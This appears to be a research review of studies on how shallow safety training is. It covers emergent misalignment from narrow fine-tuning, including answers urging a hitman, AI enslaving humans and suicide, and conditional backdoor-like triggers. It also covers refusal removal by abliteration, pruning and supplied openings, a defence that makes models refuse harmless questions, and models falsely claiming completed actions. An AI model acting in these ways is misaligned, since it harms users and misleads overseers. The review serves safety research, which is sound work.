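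Whether mathematics counts as superficial also depends on the test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* treats knowledge as superficial if a pretrained model can show it after training changes only the final output layer. School mathematics is not superficial by that standard, because the model still performs poorly. Yet 13 numbers are enough to improve its performance when they can act throughout the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear output layer can extract. Their objection seems right as a point about information, but the output-layer test may still help show whether training altered the model's earlier processing.

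Evidence from the weights hasn't settled the matter either. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training barely changed the effective rank of a model's weight matrices, another measure of how many directions they use, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf gave a small Qwen base model a random weight update of the same size as the real post-training update. The effective rank again changed by only about 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to around 5%. Since effective rank can stay almost the same while a model loses most of its accuracy in mathematics, a small change in it can't show that post-training was superficial.

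The critics' test is more promising, and by that test the SAILS results make safety look rather superficial. The small update did about as well as the developer's full post-training on plain harmful requests, though both models gave safe answers more than 98% of the time, which left little room for more training to show a benefit. The researchers also tried attacks that add an optimised string to the request. These succeeded 13.1% of the time against the SAILS model and 13.0% against the developer's, so the much longer training brought almost no benefit even where there was room for improvement.

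## Small changes that shift many behaviours at once

The small updates in the mathematics and safety experiments mostly improved the ability researchers were training. Other small updates also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. The compact-encoding reading predicts this, but the thin-layer reading does not.

### From insecure code to hitmen

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without alerting the user to them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about their husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about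 AI. On a set of open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, while GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

Insecure code alone doesn't produce the effect. The same code did not lead to similar misconduct when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Training on secure code didn't either. The researchers hypothesise that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers, since only an assistant that hides flaws from an unsuspecting user seems malicious.

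In another control, more relevant to refusal, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. This is a double dissociation, so refusal and general good conduct can't both depend only on a single overall level of alignment.

The effect also appears in a model that has had no alignment training, which suggests that the link between insecure code and misalignment exists before that training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model on insecure code. The model then answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a web-programming task. There it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a base model trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because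 some answers, such as a script inviting people to join a cult, could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

The broad change is also uneven across questions. After training on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when the format of a question resembled the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

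### Very small adapters and shared directions

A very small change can produce emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-1 update to a single weight matrix. Turner and colleagues found it in models with as few as half a billion weights. Some of their 14-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent, so these models were not simply broken.

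Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for the change in the activations. They took a misaligned model's average activations during misaligned answers and subtracted its average during aligned ones, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned. Erasing it from several misaligned models, including ones trained on other data, made them more aligned. The same method gave separate directions for particular kinds of misconduct, so the general direction probably isn't the whole mechanism.

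A rank-1 update could hardly change so many behaviours if they were independent, so something shared must already link them. If each had its own mechanism, training on examples of only one behaviour would have had to alter all of the mechanisms.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to identify that link with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and then proceeded as follows:

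1. They measured how much each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.
2. They took the 1,000 features with large increases and strengthened each one in the original model.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers, and checked that weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or to deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many characters during pretraining. In their account, strengthening a villainous character reduces the training loss by making bad advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more probable.

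The researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. These rewards could hardly have specified a villain's behaviour in detail, so the model probably already contained most of what it needed to behave that way, as in the mathematics example, where 13 numbers were trained.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other interventions returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning also suppressed features related to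 safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

The features seem to represent several overlapping characters rather than a single scale from good to evil. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce them. Different training sets also led to different mixtures of misconduct.

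### Weights behind the broad change

Orgad and colleagues looked for this shared control in the weights, using the same signed scores as in their work on harmful answers. They scored weights on bad medical, sports or financial advice written by an already fine-tuned model. They then deleted a sparse set of these weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice.

In every condition tested, the pruned models still learned to give the bad advice but gave fewer misaligned answers outside its domain. Deleting weights selected with one kind of advice often reduced the broad effect of training on another, while deleting random weights did not help. So narrow training can teach the narrow task without the broad change, at least when the weights that usually produce the broad change are missing. The freezing experiments give some reason for caution, since long enough training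 got around the protected weights.

Deleting the weights behind harmful answers didn't reduce emergent misalignment either, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that the two problems are distinct. A plausible reason is that they scored those weights on answers to harmful requests, where a model needs them to give the user what they asked for. In emergent misalignment, the user asks an ordinary question and the model volunteers the harm, which requires a different disposition towards the user. This explanation fits Betley and colleagues' controls, in which models trained to comply with harmful requests did not volunteer harm. The weights behind harmful answers also became much easier to separate during preference tuning, but emergent misalignment can occur in a base model, which has had no such tuning.

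A model may also learn the narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned, though the evidence conflicts. Betley and colleagues followed a Qwen model through training and concluded that stopping early would not prevent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code had learned the task by step 8, while it was still aligned, and had become misaligned by step 40. In other cases, keeping a model aligned meant stopping after 75% to 87% of the progress on the task.

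### The assistant as one character among many

If narrow training can strengthen a villainous character, ordinary post-training may work by strengthening a helpful one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. A few dimensions accounted for most of the variation between roles. The main one ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The models' default assistant was almost at the consultant end, further along than most roles of that kind.

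The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across the roles. Moving a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. For example, when told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Moving activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that told a model to play a dangerous character, and the model usually redirected the conversation instead of refusing. Harmlessness in these models therefore depends partly on which character they are playing, not only on a refusal mechanism.

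Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. In Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions were nearly identical in the base and chat versions, although the base model was processing answers written by the chat model. Stronger evidence comes from applying the chat models' axis to two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". They then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in spiritual terms. Post-training apparently built the assistant from helpful human characters already present in the base models.

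The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's position well. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection τ along the axis:

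h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (as a unit vector), and h·v is the projection of h onto v. Suppose τ is 4. An activation with a projection of 6 doesn't change, because min(2, 0) is zero. One with a projection of 1 has 3v added to it, which raises the projection to 4. Applying this at several layers cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

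The axis measures resemblance to the assistant, not goodness. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and harmful answers was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region.

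### How little training restores good conduct

A little fine-tuning can remove misalignment as well as cause it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in about the same number of steps.

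So few examples could hardly have taught the model good conduct from scratch. It must have kept most of what it needed, and the new training made it act on that again. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, which suggests that the health advice suppressed the broader misconduct without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

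*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how developers can wrongly conclude that a model has been restored. After further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, models could pass the standard tests and still become broadly misaligned when the context contained a certain trigger. The further training had only narrowed the conditions under which the misalignment appeared. Diluting the bad data with good data could produce the same result.

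### Removing only refusal

Emergent misalignment starts from training that makes a model seem malicious. Few studies instead remove only refusal and then test the model's other behaviour, and most of them use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

In some of the most direct experiments, Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal from OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 8B. Moral judgement survived in OLMo-3 but not in Llama, where the loss grew steadily with the strength of the removal. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the loss to timing, because refusal in Llama seems to be determined in earlier layers, while the model is still using a broad range of moral content.

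In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) tested the truthfulness of three ordinary chat models and a reasoning version of each. The table gives their error rates on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Model | Original (%) | Refusal direction removed (%) | Harmful fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.2 | 48.1 | 60.4 |
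| Llama-3.1 8B | 53.8 | 56.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6 | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 51.8 | 54.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, reasoning | 58.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 54.7 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

Removing the direction raised errors by 3.6 points on average, compared with 8.9 for harmful fine-tuning. Halloran emphasises how much milder the removal was, but in the last two rows it raised errors nearly as much as fine-tuning did. A general loss of ability can't easily explain the result for the Llama reasoning model, whose scores on ordinary tasks fell by only about 1%.

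The increase is weak evidence of a link with honesty, because an imprecise direction could explain part of it. Imprecision explained part of a similar loss, which Wollschläger and colleagues reduced. Removing the direction also lowered the error rate by an average of 1.7 points on another test, which checks whether summaries stay faithful to a conversation. A model that had become less honest in general should have done worse on both tests.

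In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B comply with harmful requests: removing the refusal direction, fine-tuning on harmful answers, and using reinforcement learning to reward compliance. All three produced near-total compliance, but their side effects differed. Fine-tuning did the most damage to scores for truthfulness, bias and ethics. Removing the refusal direction generally did less damage, though the amount varied by model.

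The researchers also asked the altered models whether harmful requests broke safety policies and deserved a refusal. Without its refusal direction, Llama judged them almost as well as before, while Qwen did noticeably worse. Reblitz-Richardson found a loss of moral judgement in Llama, but recognising a plainly harmful request is probably easier than judging whether someone acted wrongly.

After reinforcement learning, both models still judged harmful requests about as well as before, but complied with them. Prompting Qwen to reflect on safety before answering lowered its harmfulness from 5.0 to 1.0 on a five-point scale after reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reinforcement learning preserves an awareness of harm that fine-tuning destroys. In Llama, however, the prompt lowered harmfulness about equally after either kind of training,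 from 5.0 to 2.7 and from 4.9 to 2.5, so their conclusion fits Qwen better than Llama.

Rewarding compliance also made the models less honest. They claimed to have completed actions they had no way to perform and invented information about things that don't exist. These false claims and harmful compliance may have appeared together because both are ways of going along with a request, but further training greatly reduced the false claims without restoring refusals.

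Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of abliteration on a task unrelated to harmful topics. Two models and their abliterated versions made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, using the same evidence. The original models never refused this task, yet the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma 4 and 7.4 in Qwen3. They also used fewer words expressing doubt when criticising their own decisions, although Fafuła chose the list of words after collecting the data. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

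These results show that removing refusal can change other behaviours too, but they are weak evidence for compact encoding. Optimism about shares isn't a moral value, and Fafuła did not compare abliteration with an unrelated edit of the same size. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction pushes a model towards answering "No", so a simpler explanation is that erasing it might make a model lean towards positive answers of any kind.

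OpenAI never trained its "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that 7% of its answers were misaligned before any narrow fine-tuning. These answers were confined to a few areas, which is consistent with a separable refusal mechanism. But about half of them recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and nobody had trained the model to do that. The developers had rewarded it for answering every request, including requests for insults and instructions for self-harm, so its training did more than leave out refusals.

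Training a model to stop refusing requests on one topic can also make it less aligned in other areas. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect, which was greater where the model represented the topics more similarly. Betley and colleagues saw no comparable broad change in their jailbreak-tuned models, so the method of removing refusal seems to matter as much as the removal itself.

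On balance, these tests favour the intermediate view for refusal. A model that loses refusal usually keeps most of its other measured behaviour, with exceptions that vary between models and are often no larger than a few points. But most of the tests cover misconceptions, straightforward harmful requests or multiple-choice moral questions. They don't show whether a model without refusal becomes more willing to lie when lying would help it, or to flatter a user who is wrong.

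### Shared control without shared values

The strict thin-layer reading explains general conduct less well. It predicts that a small change will have only local effects, but the effects in emergent misalignment are clearly broader. Even so, behaviours can change together without forming an integrated set of values. In stories, characters who cheat also tend to threaten and lie. A model trained to predict such text would learn to associate these habits, so training that made one more likely would make the others more likely too. This would not require the model to represent any reason why cheating and threatening are both wrong.

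*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3 70B model that was trained on risky financial advice. After the training, it gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, and its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the aligned version, raised that score to over 74% and cut the misaligned rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Honesty and general good conduct are evidently connected in this model, but the experiment doesn't show why. The reason could be a commitment to treating people well, or that honest characters in the training text are usually decent ones.

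Evidence for integrated values would have to include some resistance to change. A person who is honest out of concern for others has reasons to reject a job that involves deceiving them, and those reasons don't disappear after a few weeks of practice. The models in these experiments lost their good conduct after training on a few thousand bad answers and mostly recovered it after training on about a hundred good ones. Their conduct was integrated in the sense that one change affected much of it. This also made it fragile, because an attacker or a careless developer had to change only one thing.

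## Experiments that spread safety over more of the network

If an attacker can stop a model from refusing by disabling one part of it, making refusal depend on several parts might make the model harder to attack. Researchers have tried this by training models to refuse while the parts they normally use for refusal are switched off or held fixed.

Whether extra components help depends on how they are connected. Suppose refusal involves five components, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each one. If all five must work, refusal fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If any one of them is enough, it fails with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The pruning studies suggest that ordinary refusal is closer to the first case, where adding components makes failure more likely. An experiment therefore has to show that the new components can produce refusal when the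 old ones are disabled.

### Loss of components

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko forced refusal into other parts of a model in four steps:

1. They identified the neurons that responded most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, about 5% of those they examined, and froze them.
2. They zeroed the top fifth of these neurons and gave the model preference training, mostly on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
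3. Every 200 training steps they zeroed the next fifth, until none of the original safety neurons worked.
4. After training, they restored all of them.

The researchers then searched the trained model again for safety neurons and removed the ones they found, so the test wasn't limited to the original set. They also tried a second pruning method and erased the refusal direction. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, before and after the training.

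| Model | Safety neurons removed | Second pruning method | Refusal direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The side effects were small. No score for ordinary abilities fell by more than 3.7 points, and only Gemma refused harmless but alarming-sounding questions more often (4%, up from 2%).

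About two-fifths of the improvement came from the extra training and data, and most of the rest came from zeroing the safety neurons during training. When Gemma had the same preference training with no neurons zeroed, its score after pruning fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Zeroing random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50, and zeroing the safety neurons lowered it to 0.23. These comparisons are a good control, although they cover only one small model.

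It is less clear that safety became more spread out. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not measure how widely the trained models distribute it. Training might only have added a backup refusal mechanism that the search doesn't cover. They did triple the number of pruning rounds, to about 15% of the neurons, and Gemma's score rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. But the score keeps the most harmful answer to each request across all rounds, so it would also barely rise if the extra pruning left the model too damaged to write anything useful.

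In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) test SafeNeuron, a method by Wang and colleagues (2026) that freezes the safety-critical neurons during preference training, without removing them, so that other neurons have to learn to refuse. Freezing neurons to protect a finished model has a different aim, which is to preserve the existing mechanism. Gao and colleagues' own method zeroes the critical neurons during part of each training step and trains the model to refuse both with and without them. It also keeps the two sets of predictions similar and updates the list of critical neurons every 200 steps.

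SafeNeuron and NeuronGuard were both applied to three models of 7 to 8 billion weights during fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. After pruning, the attack success rate was 81% to 89% without a defence, 21% to 28% with SafeNeuron and 2% to 4% with NeuronGuard. SafeNeuron lowered accuracy on the ordinary tasks by 5 to 9 percentage points, and NeuronGuard lowered it by 1 to 7.

Zeroing neurons may work better than freezing them because a frozen neuron still contributes to the answer. If the model already refuses through its frozen neurons, training has little to correct. Zeroing those neurons forces the model to find another way to refuse. Gao and colleagues emphasise updating the list of neurons. When they replaced their updated list with SafeNeuron's fixed selection, attack success after pruning rose from 4% to 29% in Llama. However, that comparison also changed how they chose the neurons, and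 Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found a single fixed list sufficient.

Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success. The proof assumes that an attacker can't reach the neurons zeroed in training, although the finished model uses them again. It also assumes that exploiting any one of the remaining safety neurons is enough for an attack to succeed, as in the chain. Under that assumption, spreading safety over more neurons would give the attacker more targets, so the proof doesn't explain why spreading should help.

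The most direct measurement of backups is in Coalson and Hong's *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026). They found a direction that controlled refusal, erased it, and trained the model to refuse without it. Then they found another, erased both, and trained again, for ten rounds in all. In a control version, they erased only the newest direction each round, so the model could go back to using earlier ones.

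In Llama-3 8B, both versions learned several directions that could each trigger refusals when added. Erasing all ten directions raised attack success from 0% to 1% in the main version and to 97% in the control. The main version was trained to refuse with all ten erased, which partly explains the 1%, but the contrast shows that having many refusal directions doesn't make refusal redundant, since the control's directions could not replace one another.

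Researchers only partly know what replaced them. The last five directions were almost inactive when the model processed harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may have learned in later rounds to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction captures. The change could be compact, since in two models a low-rank update with about 5% as many parameters as the model worked about as well as training every weight.

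### Altered openings

A model can also resist harmful openings without any attempt to spread refusal over more components. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, address the sense of "shallow" in which training changes mainly the first tokens of an answer. They began with three models of 8 to 9 billion weights whose refusals had already been removed, and let each model answer the training requests. They then ranked the requests by difficulty:

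margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

If a model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe example and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the request counts as fairly easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the request is harder. Training has three stages, from easy to hard, and the pool of eligible examples gradually grows within each stage.

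Preference training of this kind compares the model with a fixed earlier copy, called the reference model. The more the model has come to favour the safe answer relative to that copy, the smaller the next correction:

size of correction ∝ 1 − σ(β × gain over the reference)

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. With a gain of 40, the right-hand side is 1 − σ(4), or about 0.018. Kumar and colleagues replace the reference with the current model at the start of each new stage. This resets the gain to zero and the right-hand side to 0.5, so training can again make much larger changes to the model.

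They compared this with simpler training on the same data for the same number of steps, except that Yi had fewer steps in the full method. The table shows the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer.

| Training method | Llama-3 8B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) | Yi-1.5 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 |
| Growing pool of examples only | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
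| Stages with new reference models only | 36.9 | 43.0 | 24.9 |
| Both | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 |

Extra data or longer training can't explain these gains, so this is one of the better-controlled results. Scores for knowledge and common sense changed by at most about three points.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction in log probability rose from 3.3 with ordinary preference training to 9.0 with their method. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely. They describe this as deeper alignment, but the total reduction across the answer also roughly tripled, so the method seems to have strengthened suppression by a similar factor throughout rather than shifting it towards later tokens. The stronger suppression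 of later tokens still helps when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, introduced safety during pretraining, which addresses the worry that alignment comes too late to shape what a model learns. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and inserted the label after the segment. They also ended the text after any unsafe label. Post-training used the same format. The resulting models check their own answers at regular intervals and can stop partway through.

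Like the assistant marker in *Any-Depth Alignment*, these checks give the model repeated chances to act on signs of harm. The 1.7-billion-weight model resisted supplied openings better than both a standard model and one pretrained on filtered and rewritten data. But although the checks are spread over the text, they could all depend on the same few neurons in the network.

To find out how much pretraining contributed, the researchers trained another model with safety checks only in post-training. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on safety labels throughout. The latter was trained on far more labels, so its advantage could come from their number and variety rather than their timing. Training a finished base model on the same number of labelled segments would help to separate these explanations.

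An experiment in a small artificial world shows why removing harmful text may not be enough. Models learned what invented compounds do to people, and requests for a compound that would cause a particular injury counted as harmful. Even after the researchers removed every statement that went from an injury to the compound that causes it, the models gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, because the models could work backwards from ordinary statements about side effects. Removing every mention of unsafe outcomes nearly ended the harmful answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Adding safety checks to the first filtered dataset reduced harmful answers to 7.6%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

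### Further training

The same checks protected against harmful fine-tuning only when the developer controlled part of the process. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned their real-text model on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 7% of the time, compared with over 75% for the two models without regular checks. For every model, however, the researchers had mixed about 30 of its original post-training examples into the new data. They had also changed the prompt format so that the model with safety checks began each answer with one. Without these two measures, that model gave harmful answers 79.5% of the time after harmful fine-tuning and 20.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning.

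Safety checks learned in pretraining lasted longer under harmful fine-tuning than checks learned only in post-training. The elasticity account would predict this, since it holds that a behaviour's resistance to change depends on how much data it was trained on. But someone who downloads the model can omit both protective measures, and the researchers regard robustness in that case as unsolved.

Spreading refusal over components may not help much against harmful fine-tuning either. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude it from their study, and Gao and colleagues and Coalson and Hong mainly test prompts and changes inside the model. To remove refusal by pruning, an attacker has to find each backup, whereas fine-tuning can adjust all of them together. If one pathway still produces a refusal after another has failed, the training loss stays high, and further updates tend to weaken the surviving pathway.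 Backups might increase the number of examples an attacker needs, but a developer couldn't infer this from resistance to pruning.

### Whether the gains carry over

Models trained to withstand the loss of components often become harder to mislead with prompts. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's four models, the average success rate of ten kinds of reworded request fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. However, they tested their matched controls only against pruning, so the extra preference training could account for much of this gain.

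Coalson and Hong provide a better comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, four kinds of prompt attack succeeded about a fifth as often after training with all earlier directions erased as after training with only the newest one erased. Both training runs used the same data, so the redundancy itself probably helped. In Llama-3, the attacks weakened some directions by more than half but others by much less, which may have left enough signal to cause a refusal.

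Models can also learn to resist prompt attacks without redundant refusal directions. Across five models, Coalson and Hong's method lowered the average success rate of six prompt attacks to 1.6%. Another method, which trains models to withstand disturbances to their activations without building separate refusal directions, reached 2.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. A fall in harmful answers also doesn't show that safety has spread over more of the network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, sharply reduced harmful answers by training only the safety neurons, which hold less than 1% of the parameters.

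A model can resist harmful prompts and still be extremely fragile to changes inside it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to divert harmful internal states before they lead to harmful answers. In Llama-3 8B, reworded requests succeeded 16.1% of the time with circuit breakers, slightly less than the 17.8% with their own method. After pruning with the second method, the model's harmfulness score was 0.79 with circuit breakers and 0.03 with their method.

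Training against harmful openings also gives uneven protection against other attacks. One of Coalson and Hong's baselines, similar to Qi and colleagues' method, trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. It lowered the average success rate of prompt attacks from 10.9% to 2.2% in Llama-3 8B but only from 47.5% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B. Kumar and colleagues' training improved resistance to both harmful openings and optimised prompts, but they did not test whether it protected against ablation.

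### Sturdier refusal and better judgement

A defence can make a model refuse more reliably but judge requests less accurately. Deep Refusal, another defence that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested on Llama-3, trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is randomly erased. The harmfulness score was only 0.07 after they erased the direction and 0.06 after they used the second pruning method. But the model also refused 48% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, up from 5%.

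Coalson and Hong's method had a milder form of this problem. Average compliance with such harmless questions fell from 92.4% to 79.6% across the five models, and from 72% to 46% in Llama-2. Backup mechanisms can repeat the original mechanism's mistakes, and they give the model no new way to settle the conflicts that concern Millière.

After Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's training, TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points in all four models, which could be a sign of a broader change in behavior. If spreading refusal over more of the network caused the increase, refusal and truthfulness might share something important. But the researchers don't report truthfulness for the matched controls, so the preference data alone may have taught the models to avoid common misconceptions.

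Work on pretraining targets general conduct more directly. Li and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced a model's misaligned actions by adding more text about well-behaved AI systems to its pretraining data. This could improve a model's habits well beyond refusal, but, as with the personas, better habits don't necessarily reflect integrated values.
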